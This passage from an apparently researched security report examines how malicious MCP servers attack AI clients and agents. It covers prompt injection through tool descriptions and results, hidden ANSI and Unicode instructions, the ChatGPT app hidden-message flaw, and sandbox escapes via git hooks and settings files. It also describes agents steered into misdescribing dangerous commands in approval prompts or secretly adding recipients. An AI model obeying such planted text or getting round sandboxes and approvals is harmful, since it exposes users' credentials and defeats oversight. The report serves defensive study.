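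Measurements suggest that real attacks fall between these extremes. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report published with the model. An automated attacker succeeded in coding environments 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with 10 attempts and 63.0% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the formula would give 38% for 10 and 99% for 100. The formula is therefore roughly right for a few attempts and far too high for many. (The match between the measured 63.0% and the 63% in the illustration is a coincidence.)

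The competition results support the same conclusion. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, as a constant success rate would predict. But about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 produced successes in only 13 of 37 scenarios, so more attempts don't help equally in every scenario.

Assuming independence can also understate the attacker's chances. Many attacks that succeeded against the Claude and GPT models in the competition worked at least 50% of the time when the researchers replayed them in the same scenario. An attacker with a copy of the client can find such a text in private and send only that one. It would probably work less often in a stranger's conversation, but 0.5% is too low an estimate for an attacker who has prepared this way.

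A malicious server controls every answer it gives, so it could send one busy developer all 200 hostile results within days. But a model that flags the injection, as Sonnet 5.5 often did, may alert the developer long before the last one. The attacker would do better to send one hostile result to each of 200 users, since a warning to one doesn't protect the rest.

### Is the chain "usually very difficult"?

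Obsidian Security made this judgement because the attacker must misuse the client's other tools and know the victim's setup. Both obstacles are real for a chat program with no shell or file editor, but much weaker for a coding assistant, which has those tools built in. In the Cursor attack, the attacker needed to know only the location of one settings file, which is the same in every user's home folder.

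Tools are also easier to misuse when they run without the user's approval. Majeed and colleagues examined 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers and found that 62.8% run an enabled tool on the model's request alone. Not all of those applications have a tool that can run commands.

The success rates support Obsidian Security's description, "very difficult", for some models, but it is wrong for a coding client that uses one of the weaker ones. Four of the five models in the GitHub replay carried out none of the planted instructions, and contestants who could see the whole conversation still failed against Opus 4.5 in 99.5% of attempts. But the same contestants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro about once in every 12 attempts, and the COPEX results for Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3 are worse.

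This route is less reliable than the sign-in attacks but easier to attempt, because the attacker only has to write a paragraph of text, not find a flaw in the client's code. It is also harder to prevent, because switching to a more resistant model only makes it less likely to succeed, whereas updating the client ended the mcp-remote attack permanently.

Automated agents may face the greatest risk. They often work with nobody watching, and *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* notes that small, fast models are the natural choice for agents that run on every new issue in a project. GPT-5.6 Luna, the only model that obeyed the planted text in that study, is small and fast.

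## Sandboxes for server interfaces, tools and the client

The fixes for login addresses, chat windows and code generators keep a server's text from running as code. Isolation limits what hostile code can read, change or contact if it runs anyway. If the command from the poisoned build log had run in a sandbox that blocked internet access and allowed changes only to the project folder, it could have damaged the project but couldn't have sent the developer's passwords to the attacker.

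A sandbox encloses a particular process and usually any processes it starts. An AI client often has several processes, including the main program, its window, the shell commands that the model requests, the local MCP servers and perhaps a helper such as mcp-remote. Even a strong sandbox around one of them does not restrict hostile code in a process outside it.

### Server code that is meant to run

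With the MCP Apps extension, the client runs the server's code by design. Model Context Protocol (2025) announced the extension as a proposal in November 2025, and mcp.directory's *MCP Apps Spec 2026* dates the first finished specification to January 2026.

Suppose a sales server offers a tool that shows results on a map. The tool's description includes an address beginning with `ui://`, and the client fetches an HTML page from the server at that address, sometimes before the model calls the tool. When the model calls it, the client displays the page in a frame inside its own page and passes the framed page the tool's arguments and result. If the user clicks on a region, script in the frame can send the client a request to call the server's tools for more detail.

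The client sandboxes the frame, so the browser engine keeps the frame's script away from the surrounding window. According to Model Context Protocol, the script can't read the client's page, cookies or stored data, redirect the window to another address, or run code in it. Belt's icons had no such barrier because they were inserted directly into the client's page.

A client can also give each server's pages a separate origin, so the browser stops one server's pages from reading another's. Claude computes a fingerprint of the server's address with the hash function SHA-256 and uses the first 32 characters in a host name of the form `[fingerprint].claudemcpcontent.com`. Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* presents this host name as a way for outside services to recognise an interface.

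The frame can contact only the domains that the server declares, in one list for data connections and another for scripts, images and similar files. The client enforces both lists through a content security policy. If the server declares no domains, the frame can't make any external connections, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview*.

Everything else goes through a message channel to the client. Script in the frame can ask the client to call a tool, read a resource, post a message in the conversation, change what the model reads, or open a link. The channel does the same job as an Electron preload script, and its safety also depends on how the client handles each request. A client may restrict which tools a frame can call, disable link opening and log the messages. The Model Context Protocol proposal also lets clients review a page before displaying it and require the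 user's approval for tool calls the page starts, but it makes neither mandatory.

### What a hostile interface can still do

*The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of the internet security company Akamai, describes a hypothetical attack through a non-malicious server. An attacker uses one of the server's tools to store a script, which runs later when the server's interface displays it to another user. The frame prevents the script from taking over the client, but the script can still show false information, ask for a password, and read whatever the panel displays and send it to the attacker.

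The declared domains make that last step harder when the server is honest, because the injected script can contact only the domains that server chose. They do little to stop a malicious server, which writes the list and can include its own address. Even without listing its address, a malicious server can receive whatever the user types, because script in the frame can pass it to one of the server's tools through the client. The server can also mark a tool as visible only to the interface, so the model never sees it.

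A false login form may be the simplest attack. *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready* (Pik, 2026) gives the example of a server that copies VS Code's login prompt so a developer types a password into the server's page. An interface may request the whole window, which would make the copy more convincing, but the client can refuse. The client could also draw the server's name around the frame, in an area the server's page can't change.

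The client has to treat a link from the frame like a login address, because a server chose it and the client opens it outside the frame. If the client passed the link to the operating system without checking its scheme, it would repeat the mistake that Obsidian Security found in Windsurf and VS Code, and the sandboxed frame would not protect against it. This risk is inferred from the design, not from a reported flaw.

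The requests that write to the conversation matter most for code execution, because if the client has a shell tool, text posted from a frame can lead the model to run a command, just as a tool result can. A flaw found in ChatGPT in 2026 shows how this works, although it did not involve a shell.

ChatGPT's third-party apps are MCP servers with web interfaces. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026), in *Confused ChatGPT*, found that each app's page sits inside two frames. The inner frame holds the developer's page. The outer frame holds OpenAI's code for relaying requests and has a different origin from the ChatGPT page. The researchers used a documented function that lets an app post a follow-up message to the model, so they didn't have to break out of either frame.

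For the test, the researchers built a malicious app that finds tourist attractions and an ordinary hotel-booking app, and connected both to their own accounts. While the first app listed viewpoints in Tokyo, it also posted a message instructing the model to search for hotels in Osaka. When the user later asked for hotels, the model called the booking app with Osaka as the location. In a second version, the message instructed the model to call the booking app at once, and the model did so although the user had not asked for a hotel.

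Both versions worked on all six ChatGPT models the researchers tried, including GPT 5.5 Thinking, although GPT 5.2 Thinking needed different wording. They ran several sessions per model without reporting success rates, so the results show that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

OpenAI's code also accepted two undocumented parameters. One gave the message the priority of a system instruction, which ranks above the user's own words, and the other hid the message from the user. In May 2026, 75 of the 888 listed apps used the follow-up function, for example to ask the model to summarise results. None of the apps whose code the researchers could analyse used either parameter. The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI, but the parameters still worked when they wrote the paper.

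Reviewing an app before publication wouldn't reliably catch such a message, because some apps build their messages at runtime from text their own servers supply. MCP Apps lets a client inspect the page in advance, but this review has a similar weakness, because the page may load scripts from a declared domain and the server can change those scripts later.

Wang and colleagues suggest removing the hidden parameters and labelling each message with the app that sent it. They consider this a partial remedy because every app would still write to one shared conversation. In their ideal design, each app has its own conversation with the model, and the main conversation receives only results that have passed a check. But the checker would also be a language model, and it would have to read a hostile message to judge it, so the message could steer the checker too.

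Script could also escape the frame through a flaw in the browser engine or the client. Pik argues that an escape in a browser tab affects only that tab, while an escape in a code editor exposes the source code, the terminal and every connected server. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) makes a similar point about how much an AI client can access. The damage would depend on how the client is built, though, because script that left the frame would still be in the client's window and would need a bridge to reach the machine.

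### Sandboxes around commands and scripts

A client can restrict the commands and scripts that its model runs in several ways. The lightest is to start the command as an ordinary process and have the operating system refuse some of its file and network requests. macOS has a built-in framework for this, Seatbelt, and Linux programs often use a tool called bubblewrap. A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and network, but the program still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it separates the program more strongly from the rest of the machine.

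Cloudflare runs Code Mode scripts in JavaScript isolates, which are areas of memory that a single JavaScript engine keeps separate. Isolates start quickly and use few resources, so a client can create one for each script. A script can reach only the functions that the surrounding program gives it, but it can escape its isolate through a bug in the engine or a function that allows too much.

Willison reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that Anthropic uses different sandboxing methods in different products. Claude.ai runs code in gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between a program and the real kernel. Claude Code uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap on the user's machine, and Claude Cowork runs a full virtual machine.

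Claude Code's shell sandbox covers the shell commands the model runs and any processes those commands start. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It can read almost everything on the computer, including files that contain passwords and keys, unless the user blocks access to them.

A sandboxed command has no direct connection to the internet. Its traffic must go through a proxy, a small relay program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The proxy compares each host name with a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. When a command first requests a new domain, Claude Code normally asks the user, or in one mode a second model, to decide whether to allow it.

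If the command from the build log ran in this sandbox, it could read the developer's private keys, but trying to send them to the attacker would trigger a prompt about an unfamiliar domain. The command could not add a program to the developer's startup files, which are outside the project, but it could change the project's code, which the developer might later run without a sandbox.

Anthropic says that a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. If it limits only file access, a hijacked command could send out every key it can read. If it limits only network access, the command could change a program outside the sandbox and have that program make the connection.

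Users can also give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a real credential. When a command sends a request to an approved host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value, much as Cloudflare's design adds login tokens outside the script. A hostile command can't steal the credential, though it can still use it on the approved host.

### What the shell sandbox leaves out

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not Claude's tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages, which run inside the main program and follow permission rules. Local MCP servers, scripts that the user has attached to Claude Code's events, and several other helper programs also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. In Cursor, Abu's Slack message led the model to edit a settings file. A sandbox around shell commands would not have applied to an edit made with a file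 tool.

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user enables it, and it isn't available on Windows outside WSL2. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to stop. A command that fails inside the sandbox may run again outside it. The user normally has to approve this, but not if a rule already allows the command or Claude Code is in the mode that skips permission prompts. Users can turn off these retries.

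Anthropic lists gaps that the sandbox has even when it is on. The proxy checks only the host name that a command gives and doesn't normally look inside encrypted traffic, so hostile code may be able to disguise its real destination. An approved domain as broad as `github.com` also gives an attacker somewhere to upload data. In the mode that skips prompts, commands can contact any domain that the user hasn't blocked, unless the user has set a strict list.

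A sandboxed command can sometimes get around its restrictions by having a program outside the sandbox act for it. For example, access to Docker's control socket lets a command start containers with access to the whole machine. On macOS, the sandbox blocks the system messages that the `open` command uses, because a sandboxed command could otherwise use them to start another program outside the sandbox.

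### Escapes through files and settings

In several documented escapes, hostile code inside the sandbox could change something that a program outside it later trusted. These escapes did not require a flaw in Seatbelt, bubblewrap or a kernel.

PolicyLayer records such an escape in Cursor as CVE-2026-26268. Git, a version control system, runs scripts called hooks on certain events, such as saving a change. They are stored in a folder inside the project, and before version 2.5, Cursor did not prevent its model from writing to that folder. An attacker who steered the model could therefore add a hook, which would run the next time Git performed the matching action outside the sandbox.

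Claude Code refuses writes to Git hooks, its own settings, the list of MCP servers and shell startup files, including those inside the project folder. Users can't exempt any of these paths. The sandbox also blocks files that would make the project folder look like a bare Git repository, because Git reads settings from such a folder and some of those settings name programs for Git to run.

Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a setting in a downloaded project could turn unsandboxed retries back on after the user had turned them off, and any settings file could redirect the sandbox's traffic to a different proxy. Version 2.1.284 fixed a separate weakness in the sandbox's proxy, which had connected to any address that an allowed host name pointed to, including addresses on the user's own machine.

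Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) MCP Manager for Claude Desktop execute-command Command Injection Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) describes the sandbox escape CVE-2026-0757. MCP Manager placed text from an MCP configuration into a system command without proper validation, so an attacker could run code outside the sandbox after the user opened a malicious page or file. Zero Day Initiative published the flaw before a fix was available. The remedy, as with login addresses, is to start the program without a shell.

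### When the flaw is in the client itself

In the login attack on Claude Code, the main program started the Windows shell without a request from the model. A sandbox around the model's commands would not have enclosed that shell, so the attacker's command would have run with the user's full access. Such a sandbox would also not enclose a program that a script launches through a bridge in an Electron client, because the client's main process starts that program.

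The table shows what each sandbox encloses, based on Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* for Claude Code. Claude Code's separate sandbox runtime can put the same kind of limits around any program.

| Sandbox | Server's interface page | Model's shell commands | Local MCP servers | Client's own login code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame in MCP Apps | Yes | No | No | No |
| Claude Code's shell sandbox | No | Yes | No | No |
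| Sandbox runtime around one local server | No | No | That server only | No |
| Sandbox runtime around all of Claude Code | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Container or virtual machine with the client inside | Yes, if the client's window is inside too | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Research on defences has a similar gap. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) matched published and commercial defences to the part of an MCP system that has to apply them. Most protected tools, while the client application, the network connection and the supply of servers had much less protection. The survey counts what defences claim to cover and does not measure how well they work.

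To enclose the login code, the user has to put the whole client in a sandbox. This would also have helped against the OpenCode callback attack because, with OpenCode in a container, the attacker's shell command would have run there too.

A sandbox around a whole client has to be looser than one around a single command, because the client needs more access. Claude Code needs to write to the project and to its own settings, and to contact Anthropic's servers and the login service. The sandbox must also allow connections to any remote MCP server the user has added. Hostile code in the client's process gets all of this access. Anthropic warns that code with write access to the settings can add a hook or an MCP server that runs without a sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code normally. The sandbox runtime blocks writes to the most dangerous files by default, but users have to block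 others themselves. On Linux it doesn't protect files in folders that the session creates later, so Anthropic tells users to review those folders after unattended work.

Signing in is difficult to sandbox because the client has to open a browser, which runs outside the sandbox. If the client can pass an address to the system's launcher, a `file:` address may start a program outside the sandbox. On macOS, the sandbox's default settings block browser-based logins, and the setting that fixes them also lets sandboxed code start other applications outside the sandbox. It is safer for the client to display the address and let the user open it. A client that opens the browser automatically still needs to check the address's scheme, however good its sandbox is.

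### What a container would have changed for mcp-remote

Docker, which makes and sells container software, uses the mcp-remote flaw to argue for running MCP servers in containers. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* concedes that containers don't prevent the flaw, because mcp-remote runs directly on the user's machine. Yet it ends with a comparison in which the attack takes over a traditional setup and fails against Docker's. The two setups face different attacks. In the traditional one, mcp-remote connects to an attacker's remote server, while in Docker's, an untrusted server runs locally in a container. The title also refers to 437,000 compromised environments, but the text gives that number as the count of downloads.

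This argument mixes three separate changes. The first, putting the server in a container, would have made no difference because the faulty code was in mcp-remote, not in the server.

Docker also proposes replacing mcp-remote with its desktop program, which carries out the sign-in itself. Switching would have stopped the attack by removing the faulty code rather than isolating it, as did updating mcp-remote to version 0.1.16. Docker's program now opens the login page, so it too has to handle the address safely.

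The third change, which Docker doesn't describe, is to run mcp-remote itself in a container. The client treats mcp-remote as a local MCP server, so the client's settings could start it in a container and the two could exchange messages as before. The command injection probably would not have worked in a Linux container, because `open` used PowerShell only on Windows and WSL. If the attacker had found another way to run code there, that code would have had access to the container's files but not the user's home folder, unless the user had shared that folder with the container. The login would have had to work differently, since the container would normally have no browser.

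Network limits would have protected such a container less than they protect a shell command. mcp-remote has to contact the remote server, so the attacker's address would be on the list of allowed domains, and hostile code could send it anything in the container. That could include login tokens for other servers if several copies of mcp-remote shared storage. The user would have to give each copy its own container and keep every other credential out of it.

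## Approval prompts, scanners and gateways

A guardrail acts earlier than a sandbox. It inspects text, filters it or asks the user for approval, so hostile code may never run. The attacks it can catch depend on which text it reads and when. An approval prompt shows the user a tool call before the client sends it. Scanners check tool descriptions or source code, ideally before the user relies on the server, while gateways and filters check messages in transit.

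### How clients ask for approval

Each application decides how its users can refuse a tool call. Most of the applications that Majeed and colleagues studied run an enabled tool without asking for approval, but 77.2% let the user switch servers or tools on and off in advance. One in five have neither an approval step nor such a switch. Most keep a log, which can help trace an attack but can't prevent one. The study covers open-source projects, so it leaves out closed products such as Cursor. About a tenth of its applications are background components that don't serve end users directly.

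An approval prompt also helps only if the user reads it and can tell what it authorises. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about AI agents and attributes 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, sometimes because the user would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information (some reports belong to both groups). For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. These reports can't show how often careful users stop attacks, because people don't file incident reports when a prompt works.

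Software practitioners who took part in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most production prompts show the raw command on a single line, which a programmer may understand but most other users can't. Some products ask only whether to allow "this action".

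Approving a whole tool reduces the number of prompts, but the user no longer checks what each call does. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a file-reading tool that a user approves for source code and that later reads credentials without another prompt. The paper introduces ConLeash, a program that remembers the kind of call the user approved and asks again when a call goes beyond it. In a study with 16 people, participants chose these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as permissions for a whole tool, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. The study provides evidence of what users will accept, but little evidence of whether they would spot a malicious call.

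### When the prompt doesn't match the action

Many coding agents write the text of their own approval prompts. A model steered by a poisoned build log may describe a dangerous command as routine. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) discusses this attack, which other researchers had named "Lies-in-the-Loop". The attacker can also pad a command with harmless text until the dangerous part scrolls out of view.

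The remedy is for trusted code outside the model to build the approval prompt from the action itself. Weng wrote a prototype that examines a command, states its effects and marks it "uninspectable" if it can't work them out. Out of 1,330 commands that abuse ordinary Unix programs, the prototype let 10.0% through without a warning. Out of 28,798 commands from everyday use, it marked 87.0% as uninspectable, so the user would have had to judge most of them. Adding to the prototype's list of trusted programs would reduce the number of prompts but let more attacks through. Even accurate prompts can therefore be so frequent that users stop reading them again.

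MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user a question by sending the client a message and a form while a tool is running. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested it with the official Python SDK and found that the SDK passes the server's message to the client unchanged. One of their test messages contained 400 blank characters, which could push text off the screen, and a control character that reverses the reading direction.

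In another test, a server sent the same question, byte for byte, before two payments, one of 10 to one account and one of 10,000 to another. Each payment went through after the answer "accept". The server both writes the question and carries out the payment, and nothing in the protocol ties the payment to the question. Under the specification, servers are supposed to handle sensitive matters on a separate web page instead, but a malicious server has no reason to comply.

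Kodathala and colleagues then compared prompts written by the agent with prompts built from the real call. In one test, the user asked the agent to send a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added a second recipient. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All of them approved the agent's own description but refused when the prompt listed both recipients. Across all attacks, prompts built from the real call raised the share that the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material.

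The experiment had no human participants, so it shows that the better prompt contains the necessary information, but not that users would notice it. Even with that prompt, a simulated human approver eventually let an attack through 45% to 60% of the time when the agent kept sending requests. The researchers could check for a limit on requests per run in seven agent frameworks, and none had one.

### Text that the user can't see

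A command-line client prints text in a terminal, which interprets certain character sequences, called ANSI escape codes, as commands to change colours, move the cursor or erase the screen. If the client prints a server's text without removing these codes, the server can control what the user sees, while the model still receives the full text.

Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) shows how these codes can hide instructions from the user in Claude Code 0.2.76, which did not filter them out of tool descriptions or results. The researchers built a tool that returned a description of the user's computers. In it they included an instruction to the model, in white text on a white background, that Python downloads had to come from a particular address. The user saw nothing unusual, and the model recommended that address. A developer who followed the advice would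 have installed whatever the attacker offered there.

White text would show up on a dark background, but other escape codes work with any colours. A server can move the cursor back and print a harmless line over a hostile one, or clear the screen after the hostile text. It can also display a link whose visible address differs from its real one. Every escape code that modern terminals recognise begins with the hexadecimal byte `1B`, so the client needs only to replace that byte with a visible placeholder before it prints anything.

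Graphical clients have a similar weakness with Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. A range called the TAG block contains a counterpart for each ordinary keyboard character, and common programs don't display these counterparts. A tool description could read "Formats code neatly." on the screen and continue with a hidden paragraph of instructions.

*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) compares this trick with seven other ways of planting instructions. The eight techniques used tool descriptions, input schemas, tool names, error messages, and a description that changed after the user had approved it. Rashidi wrote a malicious server and a client that connected to it and recorded four facts about each technique.

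| What the client recorded | Techniques |
|---|---|
| The planted text arrived in the data that a client gives its model | 8 of 8 |
| The text got past a keyword filter | 4 of 8 |
| The text was invisible in the approval view | 1 of 8 (TAG block) |
| The protocol required a new approval after a change | 0 of 8 |

The filter flagged a text only if it contained both a commanding phrase, such as "you must", and a sensitive word, such as "password". It flagged none of 25 ordinary descriptions. Two of the techniques evaded it by phrasing the instruction as a parameter's description or default value. Another evaded it by giving a hostile tool the name of a trusted one. Only the technique that used the TAG block got past both the filter and the approval view.

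Rashidi repeated the test with three Python libraries for building servers and got identical results, which the paper presents as evidence that the fault lies in the protocol rather than in one product. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the libraries belong to the official programming kit and the third uses that kit's message definitions. Rashidi also used the same custom filter and approval view throughout, so changing the server library could hardly affect them. The study didn't test a released client or check whether a model would understand the hidden characters and act on them. It does show that all three libraries deliver text containing these characters intact, and that MCP lets a client show the user something different from what the model reads.

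Rashidi recommends that clients show a visible mark for any character they can't display, or reject the description. Clients should also store a fingerprint of each approved description and ask for approval again if it changes. Trail of Bits's mcp-context-protector, a program that runs between client and server, does much of this. It blocks changed descriptions until the user approves them and neutralises terminal codes. Checking for changes can catch a server that turns hostile later, but not one that was hostile from the beginning, because it accepts whatever the server sends first.

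Even an accurate approval prompt appears only after the model has read every tool description. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) shows that a malicious server can therefore influence the model without anyone calling its tools. The researchers wrote a tool description claiming that the user's operating system required an extra command before every shell command, and clients including Claude Desktop followed it when they used other tools. The prompt would then name a shell tool that the user trusts, with the attacker's addition inside the command. The researchers point out that such an addition is hard to recognise because people often consult an assistant about things they don't know well.

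### Scanners of descriptions and code

A scanner can examine a server before the user has to judge anything. The simplest kind fetches the tool list and compares it with known patterns. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes the offline mode of Cisco's MCP scanner, which applies ten sets of text patterns to tool descriptions and input schemas. The paper's comparison with the scanner had to exclude 2,068 test sessions because their hostile text arrived through files, web pages and other channels, so there was no MCP server to scan.

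Zhao and colleagues tested two other scanners on 120 malicious servers they had generated, ten for each of their twelve attack classes. The first, mcp-scan, found four of them, all with poisoned tool descriptions. The second, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, uses a language model to read configuration files and source code. It found all ten servers with hostile start-up code, but only four of the ten with poisoned tool descriptions and two of the ten with hostile tool output. It found none of the ten in the server metadata class, which includes commands hidden in sign-in metadata, although the generated servers may not have contained any such commands.

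Both scanners also have practical drawbacks. AI-Infra-Guard took about ten minutes and $0.50 per server. To scan a local server, mcp-scan has to start it, so hostile start-up code runs before the scan finishes. If a remote server requires a login, a scanner must sign in as a client would to fetch the tool list. A scanner that opens the login address unsafely could be vulnerable to the mcp-remote attack, though no such case is on record.

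A scanner that catches more attacks may also raise many false alarms. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner of agent skills, which are folders of instructions that an agent loads much as it loads tool descriptions. The scanner flagged 73 of 80 malicious skills and 33 of 60 harmless ones. If one skill in a hundred were malicious and these rates held, only about one in 60 flagged skills would be malicious. A user who checked a few dozen flagged skills and found no attacks might reasonably start ignoring the scanner.

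*VIPER-MCP* (2026) finds that Cisco's scanner for MCP servers raises some false alarms because its language model judges a tool by its description, and so labels legitimate but powerful tools unsafe. VIPER-MCP traces data through the server's code and confirms each suspected flaw by running the server. It raised no false alarms on servers without known flaws. But it looks for honest servers that mishandle a client's input, whereas the attacks in this report go from server to client.

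Detectors of deliberately malicious tool code have a similar problem. *MalTool* (2026) found that they missed many malicious tools and flagged many real-world tools. Two of the researchers inspected 200 flagged tools and found no explicit malicious behaviour in any of them. Scanners also often disagree with one another. In *After the Party* (2026), three scanners of skills published for the AI agent OpenClaw disagreed on 38% of the listings that all three had covered (23,702 of 61,990).

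With a remote server, users also can't verify that the published source code matches the code running on the attacker's machine. The server can respond differently to a scanner than to a user.

### Gateways and filters

A gateway relays messages between the client and its servers. It can keep a list of permitted tools, require approvals, record traffic and filter text. Unlike a scanner that checks tool descriptions, it can inspect tool results, such as the poisoned build log, before they reach the model.

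MCP-Guard is one such filter. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe its three stages in *MCPGuard*, a survey with nearly the same name. Text patterns first reject obvious attacks quickly. A neural network trained on MCP attacks then scores the remaining text, and a separate language model helps decide uncertain cases. This order reserves the slow, compute-heavy step for the few messages that need it.

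Detectors' measured results depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries to evade them. According to *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026), trained classifiers recognise malicious tool descriptions well, even though no single feature marks a description as malicious. They rely on the overall wording, which an attacker can change. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) used optimised tool descriptions to deceive agents and ran each detector 20 times. The strongest evasion got past every detector, and the best detection rate was 6.36%, achieved by MCP-Guard.

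They also tried PromptLocate, a prompt injection detector, but excluded it from the comparison because it flagged every harmless description. Tool descriptions look like instructions because they normally explain when and how the model should use the tool. Tool results such as build logs pose the same difficulty, though the experiment covered only descriptions, and detection rates for hostile results may differ. An attacker who runs a malicious server controls both. Some scanners, including mcp-scan and AI-Infra-Guard, are open source, so the attacker can run drafts through a private copy until one passes. Tests on fixed examples don't measure how well a filter resists this.

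Filtering can't replace escaping in the client either. Which characters need escaping depends on whether the client will put a result into a web page, a shell command or a script, and a gateway usually doesn't have that information. Encoding every angle bracket would corrupt results that contain source code. Removing only markup that looks dangerous would run into the same problem that made DeepChat's text patterns fail. The client can escape the text for the place where it will be used because it has that information.

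### What each guardrail sees

The mcp-remote attack finished during sign-in, before there were any tool descriptions to scan, tool calls to approve or results to filter, so detection rates don't matter against it. OpenCode's users started the sign-in themselves, but they were agreeing to log in to a server and never saw the address as a command.

A gateway that takes over the sign-in, as Docker's desktop program does, helps only if it handles the login address more safely than the client would.

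The table compares the guardrails across the four routes from a server's text to running code. The entries are inferred from what each guardrail reads and when, not from measured rates.

| Guardrail | Login address | Script in the client's window | Data evaluated as code | Model persuaded to run a command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of tool calls | No: the attack comes first | Rarely: the user sees the call, not the result | Rarely: the user sees the call, not the result | Yes, if the prompt shows the real command and the user understands it |
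| Scanner of tool descriptions | No | Only script in a description | Only code in a description | Partly: misses reworded descriptions and all results |
| Scanner of server code | Only if the code that sends the address is available | Only if the code contains the script | Only if the code contains the hostile text | Partly: weak on misleading prose |
| Fingerprints of approved descriptions | No | Only if a description changes | Only if a description changes | Only if a description changes |
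| Filter on tool results | No, unless it also handles sign-in | Partly: misses icons and login addresses | Partly: doesn't know how the client will use the text | Partly: misses text that resembles an ordinary result |

Of these guardrails, only approval prompts clearly protect the user, and only against attacks that persuade the model to run a command. The model has to request the command, so the user can refuse it. The client's own code makes no such request when it opens a URL or renders an icon, so the user has no chance to refuse.

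### What the mapping of defences left uncovered

The mapping by Rostamzadeh and colleagues shows which of 49 kinds of attack each of 13 defences covers. Coverage was best for the sites that distribute servers, where one product, ToolHive, covered every attack. The best coverage for the client application was 38%. For the network connection, the product MCP-Gateway did best, covering 50% of attacks, while most other defences covered no attacks. None of the 13 covered hostile binary files, which exploit a flaw in the program that opens them, or attacks that redirect an agent's sequence of steps. Only MCP-Guard covered remote code execution.

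These percentages are judgements, not test results, and some are inconsistent. In the text, every product except MCP-Gateway gets 0% for the network connection, but a summary table lists MCP-Guard and another product, AIM-Guard-MCP, at 25% each.

The entry for the mcp-remote flaw is the most doubtful. The mapping lists MCP-Guard and AIM-Guard-MCP as covering it, although the summary table gives MCP-Guard 0% for the group of attacks that includes it. AIM-Guard-MCP intervenes when an agent is choosing its next action, but this attack did not involve a choice by the agent. MCP-Guard inspects traffic between models and tools, so it could have helped only if the sign-in metadata had also passed through it and its patterns had recognised PowerShell syntax in a login address. Neither product removes the faulty call, and the mapping itself places the first line of defence in the client's own code.

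## Whether a malicious server is the client's responsibility

Some client developers don't accept responsibility for malicious servers. A month after Pillar Security reported the sign-in flaw in OpenCode, the company behind it replied that malicious MCP servers are "outside their threat model", according to Poireault. A threat model is a developer's list of the attacks that a program should withstand. OpenCode's security policy excludes "MCP server behavior" because "External MCP servers you configure are outside our trust boundary". It also excludes malicious configuration files, because users control their own configuration.

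The argument against holding the client responsible is that choosing a server means trusting it, so if the server does harm, the user chose badly and the client has no flaw to fix. This argument has some merit, because no developer can vouch for every service that a user connects. Anthropic also advises Claude Code users to write their own servers or use ones from providers they trust.

Still, the policy's wording doesn't fit the flaw very well. The server only sent a string. OpenCode's launcher passed it to PowerShell, and OpenCode's developers stopped the attack by changing their own code.

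### What the user agreed to

Users often have little to go on when they choose a server. OX Security submitted a harmless test payload to 11 MCP server directories, and nine published it without a security review, according to TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. GitHub rejected it, and Cline did not respond. The protocol doesn't give users much more to go on. Its July 2026 revision warns clients not to rely on a server's self-reported name for security decisions, and the work listed by MCP's Security Interest Group still includes requirements for establishing that a server is what it claims to be.

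Sometimes the user did not choose to add the malicious server. Dive, a desktop client, had a flaw described by He and colleagues that let a crafted link add an attacker's server, or replace an existing one, without adequate confirmation. In the Windsurf attack, the model registered the server.

A server can also become malicious after users have come to trust it. Eleven of the 24 flaws that He and colleagues collected are in servers, and most of those are command injection, remote code execution or path traversal (tricking a program into opening files outside its permitted folder). An attacker who takes over a remote server through such a flaw can change what it sends to every connected client.

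If the client connects over plain HTTP, an attacker on the same local network can answer in the server's place, as JFrog's researchers noted. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires login services to use HTTPS, but that rule alone doesn't stop this attack. An attacker who can alter the MCP server's first reply can specify their own login service with a valid HTTPS address, so the connection to the MCP server needs HTTPS too.

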